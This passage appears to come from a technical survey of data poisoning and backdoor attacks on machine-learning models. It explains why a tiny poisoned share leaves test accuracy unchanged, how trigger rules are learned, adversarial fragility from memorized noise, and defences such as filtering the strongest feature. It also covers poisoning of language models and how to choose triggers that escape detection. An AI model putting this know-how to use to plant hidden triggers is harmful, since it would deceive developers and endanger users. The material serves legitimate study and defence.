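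Suppose that β is 2d. The votes then have weights of about 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and all the votes after the first add up to only 0.645. The nearest neighbour outvotes everyone else, so the prediction is wrong about as often as a single label is, which is with probability p. Real distances are less regular than this, but the proof for any β above d follows similar reasoning. Some fixed number k of nearest neighbours decides the prediction. If all k have correct labels, so does the prediction, and the chance that at least one of them has a flipped label is at most kp. Allowing for the irregular distances, Barzilai and colleagues prove that

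clean error ≤ C × p × (log(1/p))^(1/(1 − d/β)),

where C depends only on the ratio β/d. Apart from the logarithm, then, the error on correctly labelled inputs is at most proportional to the noise rate. They also prove a lower bound, a power of p, so the cost never quite disappears. This is tempered overfitting.

If β equals d, the weights are about 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and their sum grows without limit. With enough data, the many correctly labelled neighbours outweigh the few with flipped labels, and the overfitting is benign, as Devroye and colleagues proved in 1998.

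If β is below d, votes lose weight so slowly with distance that distant examples can decide the outcome. Barzilai and colleagues simulated this with 2,000 points on a line, about 90% of them in one interval with the label +1 and the rest in another with the label −1. As β fell below 1, the error quickly rose to 10% at every noise level, because the larger group outvoted the smaller one even in the smaller group's interval. They call this catastrophic because the error does not shrink with the noise, although a 10% error would count as tempered under Mallinar and colleagues' definition. The distant votes would have the same effect if every label were correct, so a model trained on clean data would do just as badly, and comparing the two models would not expose the flipped labels.

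On the surface of a sphere in three dimensions, the best exponent was 2, the dimension of the surface. Nobody knows this dimension exactly for real data. Barzilai and colleagues suggest guessing high, because an exponent that is too large leads to tempered overfitting, while one that is too small can lead to catastrophic overfitting.

### What a share of 0.00016% would cost

In the language-model experiments of Souly, Rando and colleagues, poison made up as little as 0.00016% of the training text, or 1.6 parts per million. If, for illustration, poisoned text did as much harm as randomly wrong labels and the slope were one, the model would make 1.6 extra errors per million ordinary inputs. On a benchmark of 10,000 questions, the expected number of extra errors would be 0.016, so about one such benchmark in sixty would contain any extra errors.

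Nobody could see this against the ordinary sampling error of a test. If a model's true accuracy is a and the test has n independent questions, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

√(a(1 − a)/n).

At 80% accuracy and 10,000 questions, the standard error is 0.4 percentage points, which is 2,500 times the effect. Reducing it to the size of the effect, 1.6 parts per million, would take 0.16/(0.0000016)², or about 6 × 10¹⁰ questions. An effect should be at least twice its standard error to be credible, which raises the number to about 2.5 × 10¹¹. This assumes that the clean model's accuracy is known exactly.

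Even when both models answer the same questions, the test needs a great many of them, because two training runs on the same data usually produce models that disagree on some questions by chance. If the models disagree on 5% of the questions, the test still needs about 8 × 10¹⁰ questions.

The logarithmic factor in the Nadaraya–Watson bound makes the worst case larger. With β equal to 2d, the factor is about 178 at this share, so the bound allows around 285 extra errors per million, multiplied by the unspecified constant C. If C is close to 1, that is still less than a tenth of the standard error of a 10,000-question benchmark.

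When the poisoned share is very small, an unchanged test score is expected from any model whose overfitting is benign or tempered, so it is not evidence for spikes or any other special mechanism.

### Larger shares, and why the attack works at all

By the same arithmetic, this explanation fails for larger poison shares. If accuracy fell by one point for each 1% of the data poisoned, a poison share of about 0.8% would be detectable on a 10,000-question benchmark at 80% accuracy, because the loss would be twice the standard error. Many backdoor experiments poison between 1% and 10% of the data, so a proportional loss of one to ten points would be easy to see.

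The slope varies between models, so the fairer comparison is between random and triggered labels on the same model. Khan and Abusaqer's random forest lost so little accuracy even to random labels that it is not much use here. Logistic regression is more informative, because random wrong labels lowered its accuracy almost thirty times as much as the same share of wrong labels marked with a white square. The share therefore cannot explain the difference.

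A small share also fails to explain why the attack succeeds. If 1.6 parts per million were too little to affect a model at all, the model would not learn the trigger. The Nadaraya–Watson method shows how poison can have a tiny average effect but a large local one. When β is above d, the prediction depends on the labels of a few close neighbours, and near a triggered input all of these may be poisoned, however small the poison's share of the whole training set. The effect then depends on where the poisoned examples lie, which the theorem about random flips does not cover.

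### A cost that average error hides

Fitting wrong labels can make a model easier to fool even when its average error barely changes. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, often too little for a person to notice, to make the model get it wrong. The change is usually computed separately for each input, whereas a backdoor trigger is one pattern that works on many inputs. Adversarial error is the share of inputs for which some change no larger than a set size produces a wrong answer.

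Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, tested the connection on a small, controlled task. They took one picture of a 0 and one of a 1 from MNIST and made 4,000 training examples by adding random pixel noise to them. They then flipped some of the labels, trained a network with four fully connected layers, and searched for adversarial examples in which each pixel changed by at most a quarter of its range. When the noise was weak, the network could not tell the examples apart well enough to memorize the wrong labels, and its ordinary test error and adversarial error both stayed low. When the noise was strong, the network fitted every label, and for a range of flip rates its test error stayed very close to zero while its adversarial error jumped.

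Most of the adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training examples in the network's internal representation. This suggests that an attacker succeeds by moving an input towards a memorized mistake. As Sanyal and colleagues randomized more labels in the full MNIST data, adversarial error rose much faster than ordinary error.

They also prove a theorem that applies to every interpolating classifier. In its simplest form, suppose that the data fall into K equally likely clusters, that each cluster contains only one class, and that the attacker can move an input anywhere within its cluster. Once every cluster contains a mislabelled training example, the attacker can turn any input into a memorized mistake. With probability at least 1 − δ, this takes no more than about

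K × ln(K/δ)

wrong labels. For 100 clusters and δ = 1%, that is 921 wrong labels. The classifier's ordinary error can meanwhile be zero, if it is wrong only at the exact points it memorized.

The formula depends on the number of wrong labels, not their share, so 921 are enough whether the training set has ten thousand examples or a billion. Ordinary error in the tempered regime depends on the share. An attacker could therefore add enough wrong labels to a very large data set to make the model vulnerable without changing its test score. Sanyal and colleagues warn that this is a security threat.

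It is less clear how far the theorem applies to real images. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, removed the assumption about clusters. They prove that with enough noisy data from any bounded region, every interpolating classifier is vulnerable on at least a quarter of inputs. The amount of data required depends on how many small balls it takes to cover the region. For MNIST, their rough estimate is more than 10⁷⁸⁴ examples, while experiments show the effect with 50,000.

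No general theorem can close this gap without further assumptions. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, Paleka and Sanyal show that some classifier can fit 1.01^d noisy examples and still have almost no adversarial error. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and in that many dimensions the limit is about 2 × 10¹³ examples. The classifier's spikes are so narrow and far apart that even an attacker can rarely reach one. Trained networks are much more vulnerable than this, so the way they fit the wrong labels must also matter. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) gives one possible reason. It reports that three image networks showed less preference for coarse, low-frequency features, which are harder to disturb with small changes, when more of their training labels were random.

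### Benign on average, fragile under attack

The linear regression theory from the first account shows how benign overfitting itself can cause this fragility. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (Hao and Zhang, 2024) analyzes the minimum-norm solution under the conditions for benign overfitting, when an attacker can move each test input by a fixed distance. As the training set grows, the ordinary excess error goes to zero, but the error under attack increases without limit, even though the true function is not sensitive to small changes.

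In the earlier example, with 100 flipped labels and 10,000 tail coordinates, suppose the signal is always +10 or −10, and the model multiplies it by 0.1 to get +1 or −1. Each flipped label adds a correction of length 0.02 to the tail weights. The 100 corrections are nearly at right angles to each other, so their combined length is √100 × 0.02 = 0.2.

The flipped labels typically shift a fresh prediction by 0.2 if the input lies in an unrelated direction, but an attacker can choose the direction. Without the flipped labels, the attacker would have to move the input a distance of 10 to bring its prediction to zero. With the flipped labels, the full weight vector has length √(0.1² + 0.2²), or about 0.22, and a distance of 4.5 is enough. A typical input has length 100, and a random move of 4.5 would change the prediction by about 0.01.

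If the data grows tenfold, to 10,000 examples with 1,000 flips, and the same total tail variance is spread over a million coordinates, all three ratios that control benign overfitting get smaller. The typical shift in a prediction on a new input falls from 0.2 to 0.06, so the model becomes more accurate on average. But the corrections now have a combined length of 0.63, and the model becomes easier to attack because the attacker needs to move an input by only about 1.6.

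Hao and Zhang's general lower bound on the error under attack is, up to a constant,

(distance moved)² × nσ² / (total variance of the tail).

In the example, nσ² is four times the number of flipped labels, so the bound again depends on their count. The bound grows without limit only if nσ² outgrows the tail's total variance. Under benign overfitting, a constant noise rate guarantees this, but a small, fixed number of poisoned examples does not necessarily do so. Without label noise, the minimum-norm solution stays robust. Hao and Zhang prove a similar result for very wide two-layer networks in the lazy regime. They also show that, under some further conditions, any ridge penalty strong enough to make the error under attack small also slows the decline in ordinary error.

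Label noise is not the only possible cause. In *The Fourth Quadrant*, Ranade and Sahai (2026) study a linear model with no wrong labels. The model can need less data to reach low error on random test inputs than to reach low sensitivity to attack.

For regression in a fixed number of dimensions, Peng and Yang's *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) extends the negative result from particular methods to every method that interpolates. Under attack, even the interpolating methods with the lowest ordinary error incur extra error, because an attacker who can move an input by up to a distance r can choose the worst memorized error within that distance. If ten training points are within reach and the noise follows a bell curve, the largest error is typically about 1.8 standard deviations. With a thousand points, it is about 3.4. More data can therefore make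 an interpolating model less robust by putting more memorized errors within reach, which Peng and Yang call the "curse of sample size". Narrowing the spike around each memorized point does not help, because the attacker can aim for its exact centre.

Fitting noise sometimes does little harm even under attack. In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) study adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs altered to fool it. They prove that linear classifiers trained this way can fit noisy labels and still have nearly the lowest possible error, both with and without an attack, provided the changes to the inputs are moderate. Hao and Zhang reconcile this result with their own theorem by pointing out that Chen, Cao and Gu's result applies when the noise level is low.

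In networks, adversarial training seems to work partly by leaving some wrong labels unfitted. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST's 60,000 training images, or 9,000 images, and trained one network normally and one adversarially. The normal network fitted every label. The adversarially trained network got 997 training examples wrong, 994 of which had random labels, so it still fitted most of the random labels. In another of their experiments, adversarial training lowered a large image classifier's ordinary test accuracy from 95.25% to 92.77%, and stronger adversarial training lowered it to 81.62%. Sanyal and colleagues attribute part of the loss to rare but correctly labelled examples, which the training cannot distinguish from mistakes.

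The damage also depends heavily on which examples are mislabelled. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks to interpolate a version of CIFAR-10 in which human annotators had mislabelled about 9% of the images. These networks were almost as robust as networks trained on clean labels, while the same amount of uniformly random label noise did much more damage. The annotators' mistakes fell mostly on unusual images with few close neighbours, so memorizing them put few other inputs at risk. Poisoned examples with a conspicuous trigger may be an extreme case, since they can lie far from all ordinary data.

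## The third account: the model learns a second rule where clean data never goes

Random labelling mistakes have no pattern for a model to learn, so the best prediction for a new photograph is still its correct label. But if an attacker puts a white square on every mislabelled photograph, the mistakes have a pattern, and the best prediction for a new photograph with a white square is the attacker's label. According to the third account, the model learns this pattern as a general rule. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs hardly changes because they contain no white square.

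### The best classifier for poisoned data

A backdoor can be part of the most accurate classifier for a training set even if almost none of the training set is poisoned. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, study an attacker who picks a random share ρ of the training examples, adds the same trigger vector η to their inputs, and gives them all the same label. If p(x) is the density of clean inputs at x, poison makes up this fraction of the training examples near x:

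ρ p(x − η) / (ρ p(x − η) + (1 − ρ) p(x)).

Wherever the fraction is above one half, the attacker's label is the best prediction, even if every clean example nearby has the other label.

Suppose clean inputs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in the direction of the trigger, the trigger moves an input by 8, and one training example in a million is poisoned. Poisoned examples then outnumber clean ones at every point more than 5.73 from the clean average in that direction. About 98.8% of triggered inputs lie beyond that point. A training set of a billion examples would have about 988 poisoned examples there and about five clean ones.

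Wang and colleagues prove bounds on the poisoned model's error that depend on the poison share, the trigger, and the distribution of clean inputs. A trigger of a given length works best in the direction where the density of clean inputs falls fastest. If clean inputs don't vary at all in some direction, an arbitrarily small trigger in that direction can work.

A learner with unlimited data recovers the clean classifier despite label noise, as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong at every input, but it still learns a backdoor if the trigger is suitable. A real model has limited data and can represent only some functions, so whether it learns the backdoor also depends on whether it has the capacity to represent the rule and whether training finds it.

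### Memorization capacity

Manoj and Blum define memorization capacity to measure that room. Take a class of two-label classifiers, a classifier h* in the class that labels every input correctly, and a distribution D of clean inputs. Then look for k non-overlapping sets of inputs that the class can label at will. This means that for each of the 2^k ways to assign one label to each set, some classifier in the class

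- gives every input in a set the label assigned to that set, and
- agrees with h* on an input from D with probability 1.

The memorization capacity is the largest k for which such sets exist.

A backdoor is possible exactly when this capacity is at least one, counting only the sets that the attacker's triggers can produce. Each such set consists of all the inputs from one class with the same trigger added. A capacity of k allows k simultaneous backdoors with different triggers. The theorem assumes that the clean data has no label noise and that the learner returns a classifier with no training errors. Unlike in benign overfitting, then, the model has no label noise to absorb. A single classifier in the hypothesis class fits all the clean and poisoned examples.

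A linear classifier can learn a second rule in directions where clean inputs are always zero. Suppose inputs have d coordinates, but all clean inputs lie in an s-dimensional subspace. A trigger at right angles to that subspace lies in such a direction. The classifier can give this direction enough weight for the trigger to outweigh the rest of the input, without changing its predictions for clean inputs. There are d − s independent directions of this kind, so the memorization capacity is at least d − s.

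The single bright pixel that Gu and colleagues used on MNIST is a trigger of this type. The same reasoning helps explain how logistic regression could learn Khan and Abusaqer's white square. A linear model can put a large weight on corner pixels with little loss of accuracy on ordinary digits if those pixels are nearly always dark in them.

An attacker doesn't need to know which directions are free. A random direction in d dimensions typically has only a fraction √(s/d) of its length inside a given s-dimensional subspace, which is a tenth if s is 100 and d is 10,000. Manoj and Blum prove that a random trigger of length 1 works with probability at least 1 − δ if d is at least a constant times

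s log(s/δ) / γ²,

where γ is the distance that separates clean inputs from the true decision boundary. The part of the trigger inside the subspace is then too short to change an input's true label, and the rest is available as a signal for the attacker's label.

However, a large number of coordinates does not guarantee room for a second rule. Suppose that clean inputs fill a convex region, so that every small ball inside it has some chance of containing one, and that a linear boundary divides the region into the two classes. A different linear boundary misclassifies inputs in the wedge between it and the true one. Clean inputs sometimes fall in that wedge, so no other linear classifier is right with probability 1. The memorization capacity is therefore zero regardless of the number of coordinates, and any backdoor lowers clean accuracy.

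A limit on the size of the weights can also rule out a backdoor. Suppose the learner wants a score of −1 or lower for clean inputs in one class, and the attacker needs a score of +1 or higher for the same inputs with the trigger η. The trigger has to raise the score by at least 2, so the length of the weight vector times the length of η must be at least 2. If the learner allows weight vectors no longer than 1/γ, a trigger shorter than 2γ can't raise the score enough. With enough clean and poisoned examples, no allowed classifier fits the whole training set, so the learner can tell that something is wrong.

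More flexible classifiers can have room to memorize wrong labels even when clean inputs fill the whole space. For example, the classifiers might be functions on the interval from 0 to 1 that can change label up to d times, while the true function changes only s times. Two extra changes are enough to mislabel one isolated point, so the memorization capacity is at least (d − s)/2, rounded down. Each mislabeled point is a spike like those in the first account. Memorization capacity therefore includes room for spikes as well as broad rules, and we can't tell from a positive capacity which of them a trained model will contain.

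The theorem is also stricter about clean accuracy than a real attacker would be. If one clean input in a billion contained the trigger, the backdoor would slightly reduce accuracy and so not meet the definition. The bell-curve example above would not meet it either, although its effect on accuracy would be too small to measure.

### Why the poison count need not grow with the clean data

The number of poisoned examples that the theorem proves is enough for the attack depends on the VC dimension but not on the amount of clean data. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers in d dimensions whose boundary passes through the origin, it is d. Memorization capacity is never larger than the VC dimension, because taking one point from each of the k sets gives k points that the class can label in every way.

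The argument treats the training set as two samples, one from the clean distribution and one from the distribution of triggered inputs. A standard theorem says that if a classifier makes no mistakes on enough random examples from a distribution, it probably makes few mistakes on new examples from the same distribution. "Enough" is a number of order

(V + log(1/δ)) / ε,

where V is the VC dimension, ε is the error rate to allow on new examples, and δ is the chance of an unlucky sample. Manoj and Blum apply this to each sample separately. The clean examples ensure low error on clean inputs, and the poisoned examples ensure that the model gives the attacker's label to new triggered inputs. More clean data can't rule out the backdoored classifier, because that classifier labels every clean example correctly. If 10,000 poisoned examples are enough in a training set of a million, they are enough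 in a training set of a billion, where they make up 0.001% of the data.

But the number of poisoned examples that suffices grows in proportion to V, so it can be very large for a big model. For linear classifiers with 10,000 coordinates and an attack that may fail on 10% of inputs, it is about 100,000, even if the constant is 1. The number has to be this large because the theorem covers every classifier with no training errors, including one that fits each poisoned example separately without learning the trigger rule. An ordinary training method may need far fewer poisoned examples if it tends to learn the rule.

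### One hundred flips with a shared trigger

Minimum-norm regression does favor the rule. The earlier example had 1,000 training examples, one signal coordinate, 10,000 tail coordinates with variance 1, and 100 unrelated flipped labels. We now add a coordinate that is zero for every clean input and 20 for every input with the trigger, so the trigger has a squared length of 400. All 100 flipped examples have the trigger, and all come from class +1 but are labeled −1.

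As before, suppose that the signal coordinate on its own predicts +1 for these examples, so the other coordinates have to change each prediction by −2. The smallest change in the weights that does this can be worked out from inner products:

1. A flipped example has an inner product of about 10,000 + 400 = 10,400 with itself. With each of the other 99 it has an inner product of about 400, from the shared trigger, plus random terms that largely cancel.
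2. The flipped examples all play the same role, so the change in the weights is a single number a times the sum of the 100 examples. It changes the prediction at each of them by a × (10,400 + 99 × 400) = a × 50,000. This has to equal −2, so a is −0.00004.
3. A fresh input with the trigger has only the trigger in common with the flipped examples. Its prediction changes by −0.00004 × 100 × 400 = −1.6, from +1 to −0.6, and the model now classifies it as the attacker wants.
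4. A clean input has a random inner product of about 100 with each flipped example, positive or negative. The typical total is √100 × 100 = 1,000, so the prediction moves by about 0.04.

When the 100 flips were unrelated, clean predictions moved by about 0.2. The shared trigger therefore makes the flips five times less disruptive for clean inputs and also makes them work on inputs that the model has never seen. (If clean inputs varied in the trigger's direction with variance 1, like the other tail coordinates, the disturbance would be about 0.09.)

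Training finds the rule here because the rule needs smaller weights. Fitting each of the 100 flips separately, without the trigger coordinate, takes a weight change with a squared length of 0.04. Using the trigger reduces this to 0.008, and minimum-norm regression selects the smaller change.

The solution still contains some memorization. Each flipped training example needs a change of −2 but gets only −1.6 from the trigger. The remaining −0.4 comes from the example's own tail coordinates and hardly affects any other input. With m poisoned examples, a trigger of squared length t, and N tail coordinates, the trigger supplies the fraction

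mt / (mt + N)

of the change. For a single poisoned example this is under 4%, so the model fits it almost entirely as a spike. At 25 examples it is one half, just enough to bring a fresh triggered input to zero, and at 100 it is 80%. The same training method moves gradually from a spike to a rule as the poison count goes up, and the number of clean examples does not appear in the formula.

The number of clean examples does matter if clean inputs vary in the direction of the trigger, because a weight on the trigger then adds errors on those examples. With n training examples and variance s² in that direction, the fraction becomes approximately mt / (mt + N + ns²). When n is large enough for ns² to outweigh N, the fraction depends on m/n, the poison share. The attacker in this model then needs to poison a fixed share of the data, rather than the fixed number of examples that is enough when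 clean data doesn't vary along the trigger.

### Learning a detector for the trigger

A linear model can only give the trigger a weight. Neural networks can also learn new features, and Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, work out how much this helps an attacker in a very small model. The clean data consists of two bell-shaped clouds of equal size, one for each class. The attacker takes a share r of one class, adds a trigger, and changes the labels to the other class. The model is a "quadratic neuron",

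f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c,

and the sign of f(x) gives the predicted class. If β is zero, the model is an ordinary linear classifier, which stands in for lazy training. Otherwise the model also has one feature, u·x, and responds to its square.

In the feature-learning case, Seddik and Seddik set u to the direction that responds most strongly to the trigger. They choose the other parameters to minimize squared error on unlimited data, so they can calculate accuracy and attack success exactly. Choosing u this way builds part of the answer into the model, but when they trained all the parameters by gradient descent, u reached between 60% and 95% of the greatest possible response.

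In both cases, the poison changes clean accuracy only by order r², so halving a small poison share cuts the accuracy loss to about a quarter. Relabelling part of one class shifts the decision boundary slightly towards that class, so the model misclassifies slightly more of that class's inputs and slightly fewer of the other's. To first order, these two changes cancel in the average.

A developer could look for the effect hidden by this cancellation by measuring accuracy on each class separately. Suppose the classes are far enough apart for a clean model to be 93.3% accurate, and the attacker poisons 1% of one class. According to the formulas in the proof, accuracy on that class drops by about 0.28 percentage points and accuracy on the other rises by about the same amount, so overall accuracy barely changes. The change in each class is proportional to the share of that class that is poisoned.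 The exact cancellation also depends on the two classes being equally common and having the same shape.

The trigger's effect depends on its strength A, which is its length relative to the spread of clean inputs in its direction. In the linear model, the poisoned examples produce a weight on the trigger proportional to rA. Adding the trigger moves an input a distance A along that direction, which changes its score by an amount proportional to rA². If r gets smaller, the attacker has to keep rA² constant for the attack to remain equally successful, so A must grow as r^(−1/2).

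The quadratic neuron gets a curvature β proportional to rA². The squared feature of a triggered input is about A², so the score changes in proportion to rA⁴, and the required strength grows only as r^(−1/4). If the attacker uses a hundred times less poison, the linear model needs a trigger 10 times stronger, while the feature-learning model needs one about 3.2 times stronger. For the classes in the previous example and an attack success rate of 90%, the limiting formulas for small r give these strengths:

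| Poisoned share of the class | Linear model | With feature learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 6 |
| 0.01% | 251 | 19 |

A weak response to the trigger is enough for the feature to help. With a poisoned share of 0.01%, the quadratic route is already more efficient when the feature has about a tenth of its greatest possible response. Feature learning doesn't raise the maximum attack success rate for very small shares, though. In this example, the maximum is about 98.5% in both models, because random variation in the ordinary class signal makes the attack fail on some triggered inputs.

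The neuron squares its feature, so it learns a broader rule than the attacker taught it. When poison is rare and the trigger is strong, subtracting the trigger from an input works about as well as adding it, even though no training example had the trigger subtracted.

Seddik and Seddik's formula contradicts their explanation of which triggers are strong. They multiply the trigger's length by T = √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), where v is the trigger's direction and Σ is the covariance of inputs within a class. If v is a principal direction with standard deviation s, then T is 1/s, so T is large where inputs vary little. But they write that T is large where inputs vary a lot. Their results depend on the formula, which is consistent with Wang and colleagues about the best direction.

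The experiments support the two scaling laws, with exponents close to −1/2 and −1/4, but they are a limited test. The image experiments used points drawn from bell-curve distributions with the means and covariances of real image classes, such as the threes and eights in MNIST, rather than the images themselves. With 1% of the class poisoned and a trigger of length 1, attack success on the MNIST version was 97% with feature learning and 15% without it. In a separate comparison, attacks on a neural network worked with a weaker trigger at every poison share when the network learned features than when it trained in the lazy regime.

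Seddik and Seddik suggest that their result helps explain why poisoning a language model takes a near-constant number of documents, but it explains less than that. If the trigger's strength stays fixed, both laws require a fixed share of poisoned documents, so the count has to grow with the clean data. A constant count needs a further condition, such as a trigger in a direction where clean data does not vary.

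### A stronger training trigger can weaken the attack

So far, the trigger has had the same strength in training and in use. In use, an attacker may have less control over its strength, for instance because a sticker on a road sign can only be so big. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) fixes the trigger's strength in use and varies its strength in training. It studies logistic regression and similar models on two bell-shaped clouds of data points, when the number of coordinates is comparable to the number of training examples. As the training trigger gets stronger, clean accuracy rises, while attack success rises to a peak and then falls.

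The example with 100 poisoned examples behaves in the same way. The calculation above held the weight on the signal fixed, but training can adjust it too. Suppose that the signal is always +10 or −10, and treat the 10,000 tail coordinates as the hidden ridge penalty from the first account. If the training trigger has length L, a clean input from the class +1 gets a prediction of

(0.9L² + 80) / (L² + 110),

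and the weight on the trigger coordinate is −1.9L / (L² + 110). The table shows the predictions for that input with and without a test trigger of length 20:

| Length of training trigger | Prediction without trigger | Prediction with test trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.76 | −0.65 |
| 10 | 0.81 | −1.00 |
| 20 | 0.86 | −0.63 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.52 |

If the training trigger is very short, the model barely separates poisoned examples from clean ones and fits the poisoned ones mostly through their own tail coordinates. If the trigger is very long, the model can fit the poisoned examples with a weight too small for a test trigger of length 20 to change the prediction. The attack works best at lengths between these extremes. Flynn and colleagues derive a formula of the same form for squared loss and prove that the attack's success also peaks at a finite trigger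 strength in logistic regression.

A stronger trigger improves the predictions for clean inputs because it separates the poisoned examples from the rest, which prevents the damage they would otherwise do. With no trigger, the 100 wrong labels contradict the signal and pull the prediction down to 0.73. With a trigger of length 100, the prediction is 0.90, the same as for a model trained only on the 900 clean examples.

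In this small example the clean predictions are all well above zero, so accuracy hardly changes. On real data, more inputs lie close to the boundary, so random errors in the weights cause some mistakes, but fewer when the weight on the real signal is larger. In a calculation based on two CIFAR-10 classes, with about one coordinate for every three training examples, Flynn and colleagues found that these random errors accounted for about 20% of the variance in the model's scores. A theory that assumes unlimited data would leave out these errors and miss much of the gain in accuracy.

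The most damaging direction for a trigger of a given length is the one in which the data vary least, because putting weight on a direction where clean inputs vary also changes the model's predictions on those inputs. In the example with a trigger of length 20, if clean inputs had variance 100 in the trigger's direction, the trigger would supply only about 27% of the change of −2, instead of 80%. A new triggered input would move from +1 to about +0.5, and the attack would fail. Flynn and colleagues prove the result for squared loss, assuming that the trigger is nearly at right angles to the difference between the classes.

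All three patterns appeared in a ResNet-18, a standard image network, trained on two CIFAR-10 classes with 5% of the data poisoned. This is evidence against the second account, because the poison share was the same in every run and so cannot explain why clean accuracy rose with the strength of the trigger. That rise makes sense if the network treats poisoned examples as a separate group and does so more easily when the trigger is stronger. The proofs do not cover deep networks.

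### Backdoors and natural features

If a backdoor is a rule the model learned from its data, it resembles many other rules the model learned. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can tell a trigger from a natural feature. They support this mainly with examples. In one, they pasted computer-generated hats onto photographs of cats in the ImageNet training set and left the labels unchanged. After training, adding a hat to a photograph of a dog could make the model classify it as a cat. Since some real photographs show cats wearing hats, a defender who looked at the training set would find plausible pictures with correct labels.

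Another example involves no attacker during training. A model trained on ordinary ImageNet data can classify a picture of a fish as a tennis ball if someone adds a small tennis ball to the picture. The model has learned a sensible rule about tennis balls, and an attacker can use that rule like a planted trigger.

The hat example also shows that a backdoor doesn't require wrong labels. In a "clean-label" attack, every poisoned example keeps its correct label, so the model has no mislabelled points to fit with spikes. In one such attack on CIFAR-10, Khaddaj and colleagues measured about 87% accuracy on clean images and 52% on images with the trigger. The model had learned from correctly labelled images to associate the trigger with a class.

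They also measured how the number of poisoned examples affects a model's output. They put a small red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, changed the labels of those images to one class, and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. For each image, they looked only at models that had not trained on it. On images with the red square, the models favoured the attacker's label more strongly when their training sets contained more poisoned examples. On clean images, the output stayed flat as that number rose. The poisoned examples therefore acted as a rule would, changing the output only on new images with the trigger.

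This effect levels off. In an experiment with 5% poison, each half of the data contained roughly 1,235 poisoned images, and a few more or fewer made no difference. Clean accuracy was also almost the same at different poison shares. In two attacks with wrong labels, it was 86.64% with 1.5% poison and 86.67% with 5%, while accuracy on triggered images was 19.9% and 12.9%, respectively.

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence depends on an assumption, stated or not. Some defences assume that poisoned examples stand out in the model's internal representation, and others assume that the trigger is small or that poisoned examples do not help accuracy on clean ones. Manoj and Blum prove that filtering out poison and learning a backdoor-free classifier are nearly equivalent problems. They assume that the learner knows which changes to an input leave its true label the same.

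Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. They define a feature's strength as how much the model's output on examples with that feature changes when the training set includes one more such example. Their method estimates this strength and removes the training examples that seem to share the strongest feature. In the attack with 1.5% poison, it removed 10% of the training set. Retraining on the rest raised accuracy on triggered images from 19.9% to 85.1% and lowered accuracy on clean images from 86.6% to 85.1%. But if a natural feature is stronger than the trigger, the method may remove ordinary examples of that feature and leave the poison in place.

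## Does poison act only near its own training examples?

A spike changes a model's answer at one training point and almost nowhere else, while a rule changes it wherever the trigger appears. Either can leave clean accuracy high, so researchers can't use it to tell which one a model has learned. They can instead test the model on new inputs with the trigger, check how early in training it fits the poisoned examples, and see what happens when some of those examples are missing.

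### What spikes and rules predict

In the regression example with 10,000 tail coordinates, 100 unrelated flips moved the prediction for a new input by only about 0.2. When the 100 flipped examples shared a trigger of squared length 400, they moved the prediction by −1.6 for a new input that also had the trigger.

To compare learning speeds, suppose the model has already learned the signal, so it predicts +1 for every flipped example and is off by 2. At each step, gradient descent changes the weights by a small multiple η of each example's error times its input. A flipped example with no trigger reduces its own error by a fraction η × 10,000, and unrelated flips add almost nothing on balance. With a shared trigger, the 100 examples also reduce each other's errors, and the fraction becomes

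η × (10,000 + 100 × 400) = η × 50,000.

So the model corrects these errors five times as fast. In general, the speed-up is 1 + mt/N, where m is the number of poisoned examples, t is the squared length of the trigger and N is the number of tail coordinates.

The rule account requires the model to fit triggered examples sooner than it would fit the same number of unrelated mistakes, but it doesn't have to fit them before the clean data. The ordinary signal has variance 100 and all 1,000 examples contain it, so the model learns it at a rate of about 1,000 × 100 + 10,000 = 110,000, over twice as fast as the trigger. The trigger would need a squared length of about 1,000 for the model to learn it equally fast.

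The last test is to remove one flipped example and retrain. If the flips are unrelated, the prediction for the removed example returns to roughly +1, because only its own spike was keeping it at −1. If the flips share a trigger, the other 99 still move the prediction to −0.60, almost the same as for any new triggered input.

### New inputs with the trigger

Researchers measure attack success on images that the model has not trained on, so a high success rate is already evidence against isolated spikes. Another test is whether wrong labels without a trigger cost more accuracy. They did for the logistic regression that Khan and Abusaqer trained at a 20% share, and the table shows how many percentage points of clean accuracy each of their models lost at lower shares (a minus sign means a gain):

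| Data and model | Random labels, 5% | White square, 5% | Random labels, 10% | White square, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 2.40 | −0.05 | 4.15 | 0.25 |
| MNIST, linear SVM | 2.75 | 0.70 | 3.55 | −0.15 |
| MNIST, random forest | 0.55 | −0.05 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 1.90 | 0.65 | 3.20 | 0.45 |
| Fashion-MNIST, linear SVM | 5.15 | 0.50 | 6.60 | 0.25 |
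| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

(A linear SVM, or support vector machine, is the other linear classifier they tested.)

Random labels did more damage in 11 of the 12 comparisons. With 2,000 test images, each accuracy has a standard error of half a point to one point, so the differences for the forest could be due to chance, but most of those for the linear models are too large for that.

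The forest gave the attacker's label to at least 99.2% of triggered test images at every poison share, so most of its trees must have learned to respond to the white square itself. If each tree had stored the triggered examples as isolated mistakes, averaging over the trees should have removed most of those mistakes.

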